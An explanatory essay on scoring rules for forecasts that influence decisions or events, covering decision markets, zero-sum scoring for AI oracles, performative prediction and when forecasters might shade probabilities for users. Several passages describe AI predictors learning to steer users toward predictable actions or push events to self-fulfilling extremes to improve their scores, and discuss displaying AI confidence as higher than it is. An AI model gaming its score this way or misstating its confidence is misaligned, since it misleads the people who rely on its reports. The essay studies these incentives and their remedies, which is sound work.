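Suppose a manager can run one of two projects. Her forecaster believes the first has a 0.7 chance of success and the second a 0.1 chance. She runs the one for which he reports the higher probability and grades that report by its Brier score.

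If he reports honestly, she runs the first project and his expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If he reports 0.05 for the first project and 0.1 for the second, she runs the second and his expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Unlike the mayor's forecaster, he has no stake in her choice apart from his score. He prefers the second project only because its failure is easier to predict. The false 0.05 doesn't hurt his score, since the first project never runs, and he will look perfectly calibrated on the projects that do run. The manager can't fix this by making the score count for more, because that multiplies both expected losses by the same number.

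Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in 2010. According to Chen and Kash's *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011), their main negative result was that no scoring rule can make honesty about every action the only best policy if the user's choice depends only on the reports and not on chance. For example, if the forecaster says 0.2 instead of 0.1 for the second project, the manager still runs the first, and nothing that happens afterwards can show which number was right.

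Othman and Sandholm therefore aimed for less. They wanted the user to pick the best action and to get an honest forecast for that action, even if the other forecasts could be false. For a manager who picks the project with the higher chance, they found a rule that pays 2r − r² if the project succeeds and −r² if it fails. This is the Brier score with its sign flipped, plus a bonus of 1 for success. An honest forecaster expects

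p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which is 0.49 for the first project and 0.01 for the second, so he now wants her to run the first. The bonus has to be large enough. With a bonus of 0.5, he would expect 0 from a hopeless project and −0.04 from one with a 0.4 chance, and would steer her towards the hopeless one.

### Selling the forecaster shares

The bonus gives the forecaster an interest in success. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* proves that some such interest is unavoidable in a model where an expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and the user follows the recommendation. Except in some degenerate cases, a payment rule makes honesty the expert's best strategy only if it amounts to giving or selling him shares in the user's project. Each share pays in proportion to how much the user values the outcome, and its price can't depend on which action the expert recommends.

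Suppose each share pays $1 if the project succeeds, and the manager offers two shares, divided into tiny pieces at prices spread evenly from $0 to $1 a share. A forecaster who thinks the probability of success is 0.7 buys every piece priced below $0.70. He gets 1.4 shares at an average price of $0.35, so he pays $0.49 and expects to receive $0.98. His purchase reveals his belief, and once he owns shares, he wants the manager to choose the project most likely to succeed. The payments are the same as under Othman and Sandholm's rule, since a report of r costs him r² and earns 2r if the project succeeds.

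The average value of the recommended action is the only thing the scheme gives him a strict reason to report truthfully. That average also gives the probability of success if success and failure are the only outcomes, but it doesn't determine the probabilities when there are more. For example, a project that will certainly earn $1 million has the same average value per share as one that is equally likely to earn nothing or $2 million, so the manager can't use this scheme to learn which one she has. If she also paid him for accurate probabilities, he would favour actions with predictable outcomes. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the best action leads to one of m equally likely outcomes, and a bad action leads to one bad outcome for certain. A version of the Brier payment gives an honest expert 1/m for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

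The user also has to give up part of the project's value and state how much each outcome is worth to her. Stating those values is easy for a company that counts its profits. Hudson (2025) objects in *Joint Scoring Rules* that it is often hard elsewhere, and that an outcome may change what the user values or her ability to report it. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that if she consults several experts, she must not let them bet against the project, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to bring about a bad choice.

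### Giving every action a chance

Chen and Kash show that the user can get honest forecasts for all the actions if she always leaves each of them some chance. A simple way to do this is to divide the score by the chance that the chosen action had. Suppose the manager runs the project with the higher report 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. An honest forecaster's expected loss is

0.95 × (0.21/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09/0.05) = 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30.

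The chances cancel, so his expected loss is the same as if she ran and graded both projects every time. He no longer gains by steering her towards the second project, and reporting 0.05 for the first adds 0.65², or about 0.42, to his expected loss.

The drawback is that the manager sometimes runs a project she expects to fail, which here lowers her overall chance of success from 0.70 to 0.67. She can run that project less often, but the scores then become extreme. If she runs it only once in a thousand times, and it succeeds after an honest report of 0.1, the forecaster's loss is 0.81/0.001 = 810. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes how such small chances make the rewards highly variable and expose the user to large worst-case losses. Small chances also bring back the problem of forecasters who dislike risk. And some choices are too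 bad to make at random, such as a hospital withholding a treatment it believes in from one patient in twenty to keep its forecaster honest.

*Decision markets*, an idea of the economist Robin Hanson, collect forecasts from many people. As in the prediction markets that Boutilier considered, each trader earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast, but here there is a forecast for each action, and the user acts on the final numbers. Othman and Sandholm found that even their rule with the bonus fails here. Suppose a trader believes that two actions have success chances of 0.8 and 0.75, but the market says 0.8 and 0.3. If he corrects the second number to 0.75, the user takes the first action and he earns nothing. If he raises it to 0.81, she takes the second action, and he expects to earn

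(0.75 − 0.3)² − (0.81 − 0.75)² ≈ 0.20.

The next trader gains nothing by correcting 0.81 to 0.75, so the error can stay.

Randomness alone doesn't fix this. Under one randomised rule that Chen and Kash examined, a trader who agrees with market forecasts of 0.8 and 0.7 does best to change both to 0.75, so the user can't tell which action is better. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes markets in which every action still has a positive chance of being chosen after the final report. If the market divides each trader's payment by the final chance of the chosen action, the chances cancel as they did for a single forecaster, and each trader can again expect to gain from correcting every number.

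### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson looks for a method that requires neither random choices nor a value for each outcome. He has AI systems in mind, particularly the proposed *oracle AI*, which would only make predictions and not pursue goals of its own. His method needs at least two forecasters. With two, each forecaster's score is the other's loss minus its own, so the scores always add up to zero.

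If both forecasters are honest, each expects a score of zero whichever project the manager runs. A more predictable project lowers both forecasters' losses equally, so neither gains from it. Suppose the manager goes by the higher of the two reports for each project. If one forecaster reports 0.05 for the first project and the other reports 0.7, she still runs the first project, and the one who lied expects to lose 0.42. If both report 0.05, she runs the second project and both expect a score of zero. But either of them could then report 0.7 instead, get her to run the first project and expect to gain 0.42, so the joint lie is not an equilibrium.

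Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, this arrangement leads the user to her most preferred action, and the forecasts for that action are honest. He also proves that only zero-sum rules can achieve this without treating some outcomes differently from others. The user can search a very large set of actions by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking for forecasts about each half.

The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one of them is wrong, another can gain by misreporting. Suppose Othman and Sandholm's trader is in the zero-sum contest and knows that the chances are 0.8 and 0.75, while his rival honestly but wrongly reports 0.8 and 0.3. If the trader reports 0.81 for the second action, the manager takes it, and he again expects to gain about 0.20. He wants her to choose the action about which his rival is most mistaken. Hudson thinks the assumption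 matters less if both forecasters are copies of one AI model, and lists relaxing it as future work. The assumption will usually be false for two human experts with different sources.

He tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training allowed the networks to learn how their forecasts changed the user's choice. With an ordinary score, they learned to push her towards predictable actions. They became more accurate about the actions she took but less accurate about actions in general, and her results soon stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both their accuracy and her results kept rising. In a second experiment, the zero-sum score also stopped the manipulation in networks that had already learned it. The manipulation disappeared faster when the two competing forecasts differed slightly than when they were identical,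 which is mild evidence that small differences in information do no harm.

### When the report moves the probability

In another of Hudson's examples, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 0.7. For one type of patient, the chance is 0.9 without extra care and 0.2 with it. No forecast can be right, because a report above 0.7 brings extra care and lowers the chance to 0.2, while any other report leaves it at 0.9. The best report under the Brier score is exactly 0.7, with an expected loss of 0.13, and the patient then gets no extra care.

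The unit could ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. Both questions then have honest answers, but the problem of the rejected project arises again. A forecaster who answers honestly expects a loss of 0.09 if the patient gets no extra care and 0.16 if he does, so the forecaster does best to claim that extra care would make death even more likely.

Separate forecasts are also impractical when thousands of readers each respond a little. Suppose that after a report of r, the probability of the event is 0.3 + 0.5r. A report that equals the probability it produces is a *fixed point*, and here the only one is 0.6. Honesty here means reporting a fixed point, because after making any other report, the forecaster believes a probability different from the one he stated. As before, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², but the event's probability p now depends on r.

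| Report r | Probability p afterwards | p(1 − p) | (r − p)² | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The forecaster does best to say that the event is certain, although he knows that saying so makes its probability p only 0.8. His report can now move p away from 0.5, and the resulting reduction in p(1 − p) is larger than the penalty for reporting the wrong probability.

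### How far the best report misses

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study this problem in general in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). Like Hudson, they focus mainly on AI predictors, but their results hold for any forecaster who maximises an expected score and knows his own influence on the outcome.

The size of the misreport follows from the convex payment curve G. A forecaster who has reported r receives G′(r) more if the event occurs than if it doesn't, so his own report gives him a stake in the event. If he raises the report slightly, he gains this stake times the resulting rise in the probability. He also loses accuracy, at a rate of G″(r) times the gap between report and probability. At the best report, unless it is 0 or 1, the two balance:

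r − p = s × G′(r)/G″(r),

where s is the influence, the rise in the probability per unit of report. So a fixed point can be the best report only if he has no influence at that point or no stake there. Under the Brier score he has no stake only at a report of one half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if nature draws the influence at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the chance that the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1 and is also a fixed point is zero. They also show that every strictly proper rule fails in some case with a unique fixed point, even when the probability always moves less than the report.

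Their bound on the error comes from the same balance. Under the Brier score, the gap between report and probability is at most half the influence. In the example, that limit is 0.25 and the actual gap is 0.20. Under the logarithmic score, the gap is at most about 0.22 times the influence. With that score, the forecaster in the example would report about 0.82, and the event would have a probability of about 0.71. The logarithmic score is better here because it penalizes confident errors more severely.

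For yes-or-no events, a proper rule can make the gap as small as the user likes. She needs a curve whose strictness, G″, is large compared with the stake, G′, at every report. An exponential curve works. For example, G′ = e^(50r) keeps the gap below 0.01 when the influence is at most 0.5. But a small misreport then lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much near a belief of two thirds as near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues consider it unrealistic to pay an expert millions of dollars in one range and a few cents in another. An AI system trained this way might also learn little about probabilities near one half. They prove that any rule that can guarantee such a small gap has the same defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small, and when the influence is weak, the best bound a rule can guarantee on the gap shrinks only in proportion to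 the influence.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that does. His model includes audits and, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, assumes particular forms of influence.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear influences on events with five outcomes and found the best report under the Brier score for 948 of them. The straight-line distance between the reported and the resulting probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences) averaged 0.10, with a median of about 0.08. The location of the fixed point affected the error more than the strength of the influence did. Large errors therefore don't require a contrived example. We can't infer from these figures how wrong real forecasts are, because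 nobody has measured how strongly real forecasts influence events.

An event can also have several fixed points. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the readers' reactions make 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all self-fulfilling. Under the Brier score, honest reports of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected loss, 0.09. But under their formula for the readers' reactions, the predictor minimises its expected loss by reporting 1, which makes the run about 95% likely and lowers the loss to 0.054. An exponential rule that gives higher scores for likelier events would keep the report close to a fixed point, but would favour 0.9 over 0.1.

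### Training towards fixed points

Treutlein and Hudson propose that an AI predictor should instead aim to match its report to the probability without trying to change the probability. In the simplest version, it makes a report, takes the resulting probability as given, and reports that number next time. Starting from 1 in the example above, the reports are 1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and so on, approaching 0.6. At 0.6 the predictor has no reason to change its report under any strictly proper rule.

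Common training methods can have this effect. If a program adjusts each report towards the outcome that followed it, and ignores the report's influence on that outcome, the reports move towards a fixed point under suitable conditions. But if it tries many reports and keeps the ones with the best average scores, it will settle on 1, because reports of 1 score best. Treutlein and Hudson warn that this selection can happen unnoticed, for instance when developers compare several training methods and keep the one with the lowest total loss. Training only on past events, which no report can change, gives a predictor no practice in manipulation, but it doesn't determine how the predictor will behave once its reports can affect outcomes.

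The procedure may also fail to converge. In the intensive care example, a report of 0.9 leads to extra care, which lowers the true chance to 0.2, and a report of 0.2 brings it back to 0.9, so the reports alternate forever. In the bank example, the reports converge, but the result depends on the first report. If it is just below 0.6, they fall to 0.1, and if it is just above, they rise to 0.9 and the bank probably fails. Treutlein and Hudson still think this procedure is safer than a predictor that picks the fixed point with the best score, because nothing systematically pushes the world towards bad outcomes. They think the safest option is to ask only about things that the predictor can't influence.

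Prediction markets can give a similar result without special training. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, the market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point if each trader has little influence on the forecast, and therefore little influence on the event.

### Beliefs that change the facts

A belief can also affect what it is about, which is a problem for the view that beliefs should be as accurate as possible. The philosopher Hilary Greaves published a set of such cases in 2013. In the hardest one, Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If she believes to degree x that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − x/2.

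If Emily trusts her eyes and assigns probability 1 to there being a child in front of her, each of the other ten children has an even chance of coming out. The best she can do is assign 0.5 to each, for a total expected Brier score of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she manages to assign 0 to the child in front of her, she is completely wrong about that child, which adds 1 to her score, but she can be certain and right about the other ten. Her total is then 1, so a belief that contradicts plain evidence makes her more accurate overall.

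One reply is to have Emily evaluate each belief while holding fixed how likely she currently thinks the events are. Treutlein and Hudson point out that *deliberational causal* epistemic decision theory, which Greaves discusses, works like this for a single event and selects fixed points, while its evidential rival selects whatever belief has the best expected score. But Greaves concluded that no theory of this kind gives the intuitive answer about the summerhouse, where a false belief about one child improves Emily's accuracy about the others.

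Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein reply that we should judge a state of belief by how well it fits the world as it is, not by what adopting it would bring about. By that standard, a belief of 0 in a child Emily can see is inaccurate. Someone who cares only about total accuracy could instead accept the result and say that Emily should deny the child if she can. Konek and Levinstein's reply seems to fit better with what people mean by a reasonable belief, but it doesn't help with reports. Making a report is an act with effects, so a forecaster paid by his total score over all eleven children has good reason to deny the first one.

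### Finding out whether a forecast has influence

A calibration record can't show whether a forecaster's reports affect the events. If an event's probability is 0.3 + 0.5r, where r is the reported probability, a forecaster who always reports 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, even though his reports affect every event. One who always reports 1 is right 80% of the time, but an overconfident forecaster with no influence could have the same record.

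A forecast can change an event only if someone who can affect the event sees the forecast before it is over. Depositors can affect whether a bank fails, for example, but nobody can affect tomorrow's rain. If the forecast can affect the event only through one known decision, the person making that decision can check the forecasts for actions she rejected by occasionally taking one of those actions at random. If projects with a forecast of 0.05 succeed 70% of the time when she does this, the forecaster has been steering her away from them.

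To test for influence through many readers, an organisation could randomly choose which forecasts to publish and which to seal, then compare how often the events occur in the two groups when the forecasts are equal. A difference would reveal an influence, but finding none wouldn't rule one out, because publishing 0.6 may happen to leave the probability where it already was. Changing the published number slightly would be a more sensitive test. If the forecaster says 0.6 and the organisation randomly publishes 0.55 or 0.65, an influence of 0.5 would make the events occur 57.5% and 62.5% of the time, respectively. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 1,600 forecasts of each kind, and the organisation should tell readers in advance that the numbers contain some noise. A platform with thousands of similar questions could run such a test. It is impossible for a single election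 or bank, where the only evidence is what we know about who reads the forecast and what they can do about it.

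## Do users act sensibly on the probabilities they are given?

A forecaster with no stake in an event and no influence on it may still do better by misreporting if the people who hear him respond badly to an honest number. The earlier result, that a forecaster who shares the user's losses should be honest, assumes that the user acts sensibly, which means that she believes the number, knows how much she would lose from each mistake, and chooses the action with the lower expected loss.

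Suppose that, given her losses, a gardener should cover her plants whenever the chance of frost is above 0.2, but she waits until the forecast reaches 0.5. A builder correctly covers fresh concrete whenever the forecast is 0.4 or higher. The forecaster believes the chance of frost is 0.3 and wants to help. Given his belief, their expected normalised losses are as follows.

| Report | Gardener | Builder |
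|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | leaves plants uncovered, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | leaves concrete uncovered, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| 0.5 | covers plants, 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | covers concrete, 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |

If only the gardener is listening, the forecaster helps her by saying 0.5. Even under the Brier score, he will say it if he cares more about her gain of 0.10 than about the 0.04 he gives up in expected score. If the builder is also listening and has the same amount at stake, the benefit and the harm cancel, since the two together lose 0.42 either way. For a belief p between 0.2 and 0.4, the exaggeration reduces the gardener's expected loss by p − 0.2 and increases the builder's by 0.4 − p, so it does more good than harm only when p is above 0.3.

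We can't tell from the gardener's behaviour why she waits. She may distrust forecasters and read every probability as two fifths of what they state, so that she takes 0.5 to mean 0.2. She may believe the forecast but not realise what it would cost to replace the plants. Or she may believe the forecast and know the cost, but still not act until frost is more likely than not. In all three cases, a report of 0.5 gets the plants covered tonight, but its effect on her other decisions depends on the reason she waits. If she discounts every forecast, exaggerating corrects for this in every decision she bases on one. If she only misjudges the cost of the plants, the exaggeration misleads her, as it would the builder, when she decides whether to drain her pipes.

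### Waiting too long to salt the roads

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes experiments in which students at the University of Washington managed road maintenance for 120 imaginary winter days. Salting the roads cost $1,000. Leaving them unsalted cost nothing on a mild night and $6,000 if it froze, so salting paid whenever the chance of freezing was above one sixth, or about 17%. The students knew these costs and could win a few real dollars. The probabilities were reliable because LeClerc generated the night temperatures from them.

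In the first experiment, every student saw a temperature forecast. Some also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, some saw it as a number of "days like this" out of 100, and some saw a computer's advice on whether to salt. The table covers the students who began with the more accurate forecasts.

| Added to the temperature | Average daily loss above the best possible | Failed to salt at 17–23% | Salted needlessly at 10–16% |
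|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 51% | 30% |
| Advice | $293 | 51% | 22% |
| Percentage | $223 | 65% | 10% |
| Days out of 100 | $205 | 54% | 21% |

Overall, the students benefited from the probabilities, and Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) reported the same benefit in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. But just above the break-even point, when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, the students who saw the honest percentage left the roads unsalted on almost two thirds of the days. Of the 77 students who saw percentages, 20 reported using a cutoff, and their cutoffs averaged about 31%. Leaving a road unsalted costs little extra at a 20% chance of freezing, when the expected cost is $1,200 against $1,000 for salting, but at 30% the expected cost rises to $1,800.

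These students resemble the gardener. A well-meaning forecaster could have said 50% whenever the chance was between 17% and 50%, though LeClerc didn't try this.

Hardly any participants worked out when salting was worth its cost. Of the 155 who saw a percentage or a number of days, only two mentioned comparing that cost with the penalty. LeClerc also suggests that people prefer to gamble when every option is a loss. He cites an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Offered a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. Only 22% chose it when the same options were described as 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance of no deaths. Both options save 200 people on average, so neither choice is a mistake by itself. But the preferred option changed with the wording even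 though the probabilities and outcomes stayed the same, which suggests that people can believe a forecast, know their losses and still not choose by expected loss.

### Hearing 87% and expecting a landslide

Unlike the students salting roads, readers of election forecasts sometimes don't know what the percentage refers to. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) described an imaginary Senate race to 4,151 Americans, in which one candidate shared most of the reader's views. Some people were told that candidate's expected share of the vote, some were told the chance of winning, and some were told both. With the polling errors they assumed, a vote share of 55% meant an 87% chance of winning.

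| What people read | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they stated |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

Participants who had read 87% put the chance of winning 17 points lower, yet they expected a much bigger victory than the polls implied. Some of their caution may have been reasonable. Westwood and colleagues note that the true error in polls is often about twice the sampling error that pollsters publish, and forecasters who ignore this produce probabilities too far from 50%. There was also confusion, as 38% of all participants gave the same number for the vote share and the chance of winning.

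If a forecaster reports 87% and his readers' answers average 70%, he can't tell from the average how to correct them. All of them may have lowered the number by about 17 points, or half may have repeated 87% while the other half said about 53%. If he raised his report to 95% to bring the average closer to 87%, he would mislead every reader who had believed him.

Westwood and colleagues then tested whether probabilities affect behaviour in a game with 1,171 players. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost, and each could pay $1 to vote for their team. Moving a team's chance of winning from 50% to either 70% or 30% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a 40-point move lowered it by 6.9. The expected vote share had no detectable effect. Players' numeracy scores made no difference either.

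It isn't clear that a forecaster would help the players by saying 70% when he believes 90% to get them to vote. A win was worth $4 more than a loss, so a vote paid for itself only if it had at least a one-in-four chance of deciding the result. A vote has that much chance only when the race is almost even, and players voted far more often than this would justify. Citizens may also value voting for its own sake, which William Riker and Peter Ordeshook allowed for in 1968 by adding a term for civic duty to their model of the decision to vote. Until the forecaster knows what a voter loses by staying at home, he can't say that understating the lead is for the voter's own good. It is also unknown how much understating the lead would raise turnout at a real election. In the survey about the Senate race, around 93% said they would vote, whatever they had read.

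### Overconfident advice that helps

The case for adjusting a probability is stronger when only one person receives it. The designers of an AI system that advises a single analyst can study how she uses its advice, and they needn't worry about a builder who also sees the number. Suppose she starts at 0.5 and moves only halfway towards the probability the system displays. If the evidence supports 0.7, an honest display moves her to 0.6, while a display of 0.9 moves her to 0.7, but a colleague who took the 0.9 at face value would end up at 0.9.

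In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) trained a model on thousands of interactions to predict how people take up AI advice. They then adjusted the AI's displayed confidence to the level the model predicted would most improve people's final answers. Showing the AI as more confident than it was could make those answers more accurate and more confident. They tested this on hundreds of people in four tasks with images, text and tables of data. The adjustment depends on how people responded when the researchers collected the data, so it could become too strong if users later learn to trust the system more.

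A calibrated probability can also mislead a user who has her own evidence. Suppose a doctor is either doubtful or confident that a patient is ill, the AI displays a probability of illness of either 0.4 or 0.6, and the four combinations are equally common. The table gives the true chance of illness for each combination.

| | AI displays 0.4 | AI displays 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubtful | 0.1 | 0.7 |
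| Doctor confident | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The AI is calibrated, since the columns average 0.4 and 0.6. But if treatment makes sense above a probability of 0.6, a confident doctor should treat when the AI displays 0.4 and withhold treatment when it displays 0.6. Few doctors would discover this rule or trust it.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, study when this problem goes away. Roughly, they call the AI's confidence aligned with the person's if the event never becomes less likely as both confidences rise. They prove that, with perfect alignment, at least one of the best ways to use the two confidences never treats higher confidence as a reason not to act. Designers can achieve alignment through *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the AI separately for cases where the doctor is doubtful and cases where she is confident.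 The AI would then display the four probabilities in the table, and the doctor could act on them directly.

This remedy does not require misreporting. The new display contains more information than the old one and is safe to take at face value, but its designers need to know how confident the doctor is in each case. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) examines the same property and concludes that it affects how useful the AI's help is.

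The best display may also depend on whether the user will have the AI next time. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices first judged probabilities and learned the right answer after every trial. They then practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, and finally worked without the AI or the answers. Everyone had the same AI, but the experimenters displayed its probabilities in one of three ways. The display that best matched the AI's accuracy was not necessarily the one that best taught people to judge probabilities themselves. This supports Vodrahalli and colleagues' view that designers should look beyond the AI's own calibration, but it also limits what their result can justify, because a display may help users with the current decision and teach them poorly, or the reverse.

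### Why it rained on so few of the 20% days

There is less evidence that forecasters misreport for their users' benefit. Rain forecasts are the obvious place to look for it. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared about 169,000 forecasts from late 2004 to early 2006 with the rainfall at 42 US locations and found large errors. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Near-term forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. On average, same-day forecasts were 5.2 percentage points too high, with a gap of 8.6 points from April to September and 2.9 points in the rest of the year.

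A user with a threshold of 0.1 who trusted the same-day 20% forecasts would have taken precautions and, on average, lost almost twice as much as by doing nothing.

One possible explanation is deliberate caution. LeClerc cites Allan Murphy's 1991 observation that forecasters tend to predict bad weather too often, because a missed event seems worse than a false alarm. Their motive could be concern for the public or for their own reputation, and either would produce the same forecasts.

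Bickel and Kim suggest that the software was responsible, and don't accuse the forecasters of either. The forecasters could change a probability only by changing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that fitted the new description. Since every chance up to 29% counted as dry, the program seems to have treated them all as nearly the same.

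The Weather Channel used the highest hourly chance of rain as its forecast for the whole 12-hour day. This can't explain why the forecasts were too high, because rain at some point in the day is at least as likely as rain in any one hour. For same-day forecasts, Bickel and Kim counted only the rain that fell after they had collected the forecast, which may have widened the gap in some places. But next-day forecasts, which didn't have this complication, were still 3.4 points too high.

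Forecasts for eight and nine days ahead came almost entirely from computers, yet their most common values were 0% and 60%, and only 200 of about 32,500 were 50%. So strange patterns can arise without a human motive. But the excess in the same-day forecasts arose where people had intervened, so the software explanation isn't certain. The company could have tested it by letting some forecasters type in the probability themselves. If their 20% forecasts had still been too high, the program could not have been the only cause.

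Later figures look less like systematic exaggeration. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) examined almost 13 million forecasts from three providers, covering November 2008 to October 2010. Rain followed 17%, 18% and 14% of The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts in the Southeast, Central and East North Central regions. These figures combine all lead times, so they don't show whether the large same-day error had gone. In the Southeast, it rained after 52% of the 40% forecasts but only 48% of the 60% forecasts. A forecaster exaggerating out of caution would have no reason to understate the chance of rain at 40%. Bickel and colleagues attribute the earlier results to the company's forecasting policies and tools. The rain forecasts are therefore good evidence that published probabilities can be badly off, but weak evidence that anyone shaded them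 to help the public.

### Will users learn to discount the number?

Suppose the gardener's forecaster exaggerates for her sake and says 0.5 whenever he believes the chance of frost is between 0.2 and 0.5. If his beliefs are calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, frost follows about 35% of these reports. Once she learns this from his record, she reads 0.5 as 0.35 and leaves her plants uncovered again.

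He can avoid this by being vague. Suppose he says 0.6 whenever his belief is above 0.2, and 0.1 otherwise. Frost follows 60% of the higher reports and 10% of the lower ones, so he is perfectly calibrated and she has no reason to discount his reports. She now covers her plants on exactly the right nights. Nearly all of his reports are still misreports, and they harm the builder, who covers his concrete needlessly when the belief is between 0.2 and 0.4.

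This works only if frost is common enough. In a milder climate, where beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, those above 0.2 average only 0.35, so no calibrated report will lead the gardener to act on all of them. Discounting is therefore a serious objection for dangers that are never very likely but justify precautions even at a low probability, such as a hurricane striking a particular town.

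Users also need a record to learn from. At the rate in The Weather Channel's early results, a town would have had one or two wet days in 30 same-day forecasts of 20%, instead of the expected six. Since more than a quarter of the same-day forecasts were 20%, an attentive resident could have noticed the difference within a few months, but nobody can learn this quickly about hurricanes.

Finally, the user has to be able to work out the forecaster's belief from the misreport. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that, for yes-or-no events, a risk-averse forecaster's report always rises with her belief, so a user who knows the pattern can recover the belief. The gardener can't do this when the forecaster reports 0.5 for every belief from 0.2 to 0.5.

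### When users differ

The builder's needless work is the strongest argument against exaggerating in a public forecast, but it applies only if people should act at different probabilities, not if they merely do so by mistake. LeClerc's students reported cutoffs that varied with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, but they all faced the same costs, so they should all have salted above the same probability, 17%. A forecaster could have said 60% on every day with a chance above 17% and helped the hesitant students without misleading the others about whether to salt.

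Users of weather forecasts differ in how much they lose from a wrong decision. The same problem may arise even when an AI system has only one user, because a doctor who orders a cheap scan at a probability of 0.05 may need a probability of 0.6 before she recommends surgery.

People may also differ in how well they use an honest probability. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, considers it unclear whether all users can benefit equally from probabilistic forecasts. If some can't, a forecaster who shades his reports to help them makes the reports less useful to the people who use probabilities best. Whether this is justified depends on how much each group has at stake, as it did for the gardener and the builder.

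### What happens to trust

A forecaster who exaggerates a risk may help people this time but lead them to ignore later forecasts. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, suggest that past false alarms may be an important reason people disregard weather warnings. LeClerc's dissertation cites an experiment in which people responded more slowly to alarms that were more often false.

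His own first experiment shows that inaccurate forecasts can have lasting effects. Some students spent 60 days with temperature forecasts that had twice the usual error, then 60 with more accurate ones. They rated their trust in the accurate forecasts at 2.36 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.86 among students who had seen the accurate forecasts first. They also made worse decisions with them, losing $169 a day more than necessary, compared with $111 for the other group. However, they had already lost more of their imaginary budget, which may have changed how they played. And the early forecasts were inaccurate but not dishonest, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when they discover that a forecaster has misled them.

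Honest probabilities gave students some protection against less accurate forecasts. On days when salting was the right choice with either kind of forecast, students who saw probabilities salted 72% of the time with the less accurate forecasts and 64% with the more accurate ones. For students who saw no probabilities, the figures were 58% and 63%.

Losing trust matters more for a forecaster whose users return every day and see what happens than for one issuing a single storm warning. But even the strongest warning may fail. As Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, officials warned residents of "certain death", yet 40% of those under mandatory evacuation orders stayed. LeClerc stresses that many things affect such decisions, so we can't tell whether a more measured warning would have done better or worse.

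### Honest numbers with advice

A forecaster who knows the gardener's losses doesn't need to misreport. He can say that the chance of frost is 0.3 and that she should cover her plants. The builder hears the same 0.3 and leaves his concrete alone. The gardener can also use the honest number to decide about her pipes and anything else.

This is the best alternative in principle, but LeClerc's experiments suggest that it is less effective than one might hope. In the first experiment, advice without a probability did not significantly improve the students' decisions. In the second, which analyzed data from 164 students, he explained to some how the computer had arrived at the 17% threshold and to others why following the advice would be better in the long run. Neither explanation improved the students' average results or their trust.

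The third experiment gave students both a probability and the advice, and compared them with students who saw only a temperature.

| Forecast | Average expected daily cost | Failed to salt at 17–23% | Salted needlessly at 10–16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $1,121 | 55% | 27% |
| With percentage and advice | $1,034 | 60% | 17% |
| With days out of 100 and advice | $1,054 | 51% | 13% |

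Giving students both the probability and the advice clearly improved their decisions overall, mainly by reducing needless salting. LeClerc concludes that it also encouraged precautions at low probabilities, but the table doesn't support this, since students who had both still failed to salt on more than half of the days just above the threshold. No group saw the probability without the advice, so we can't tell how much the advice contributed.

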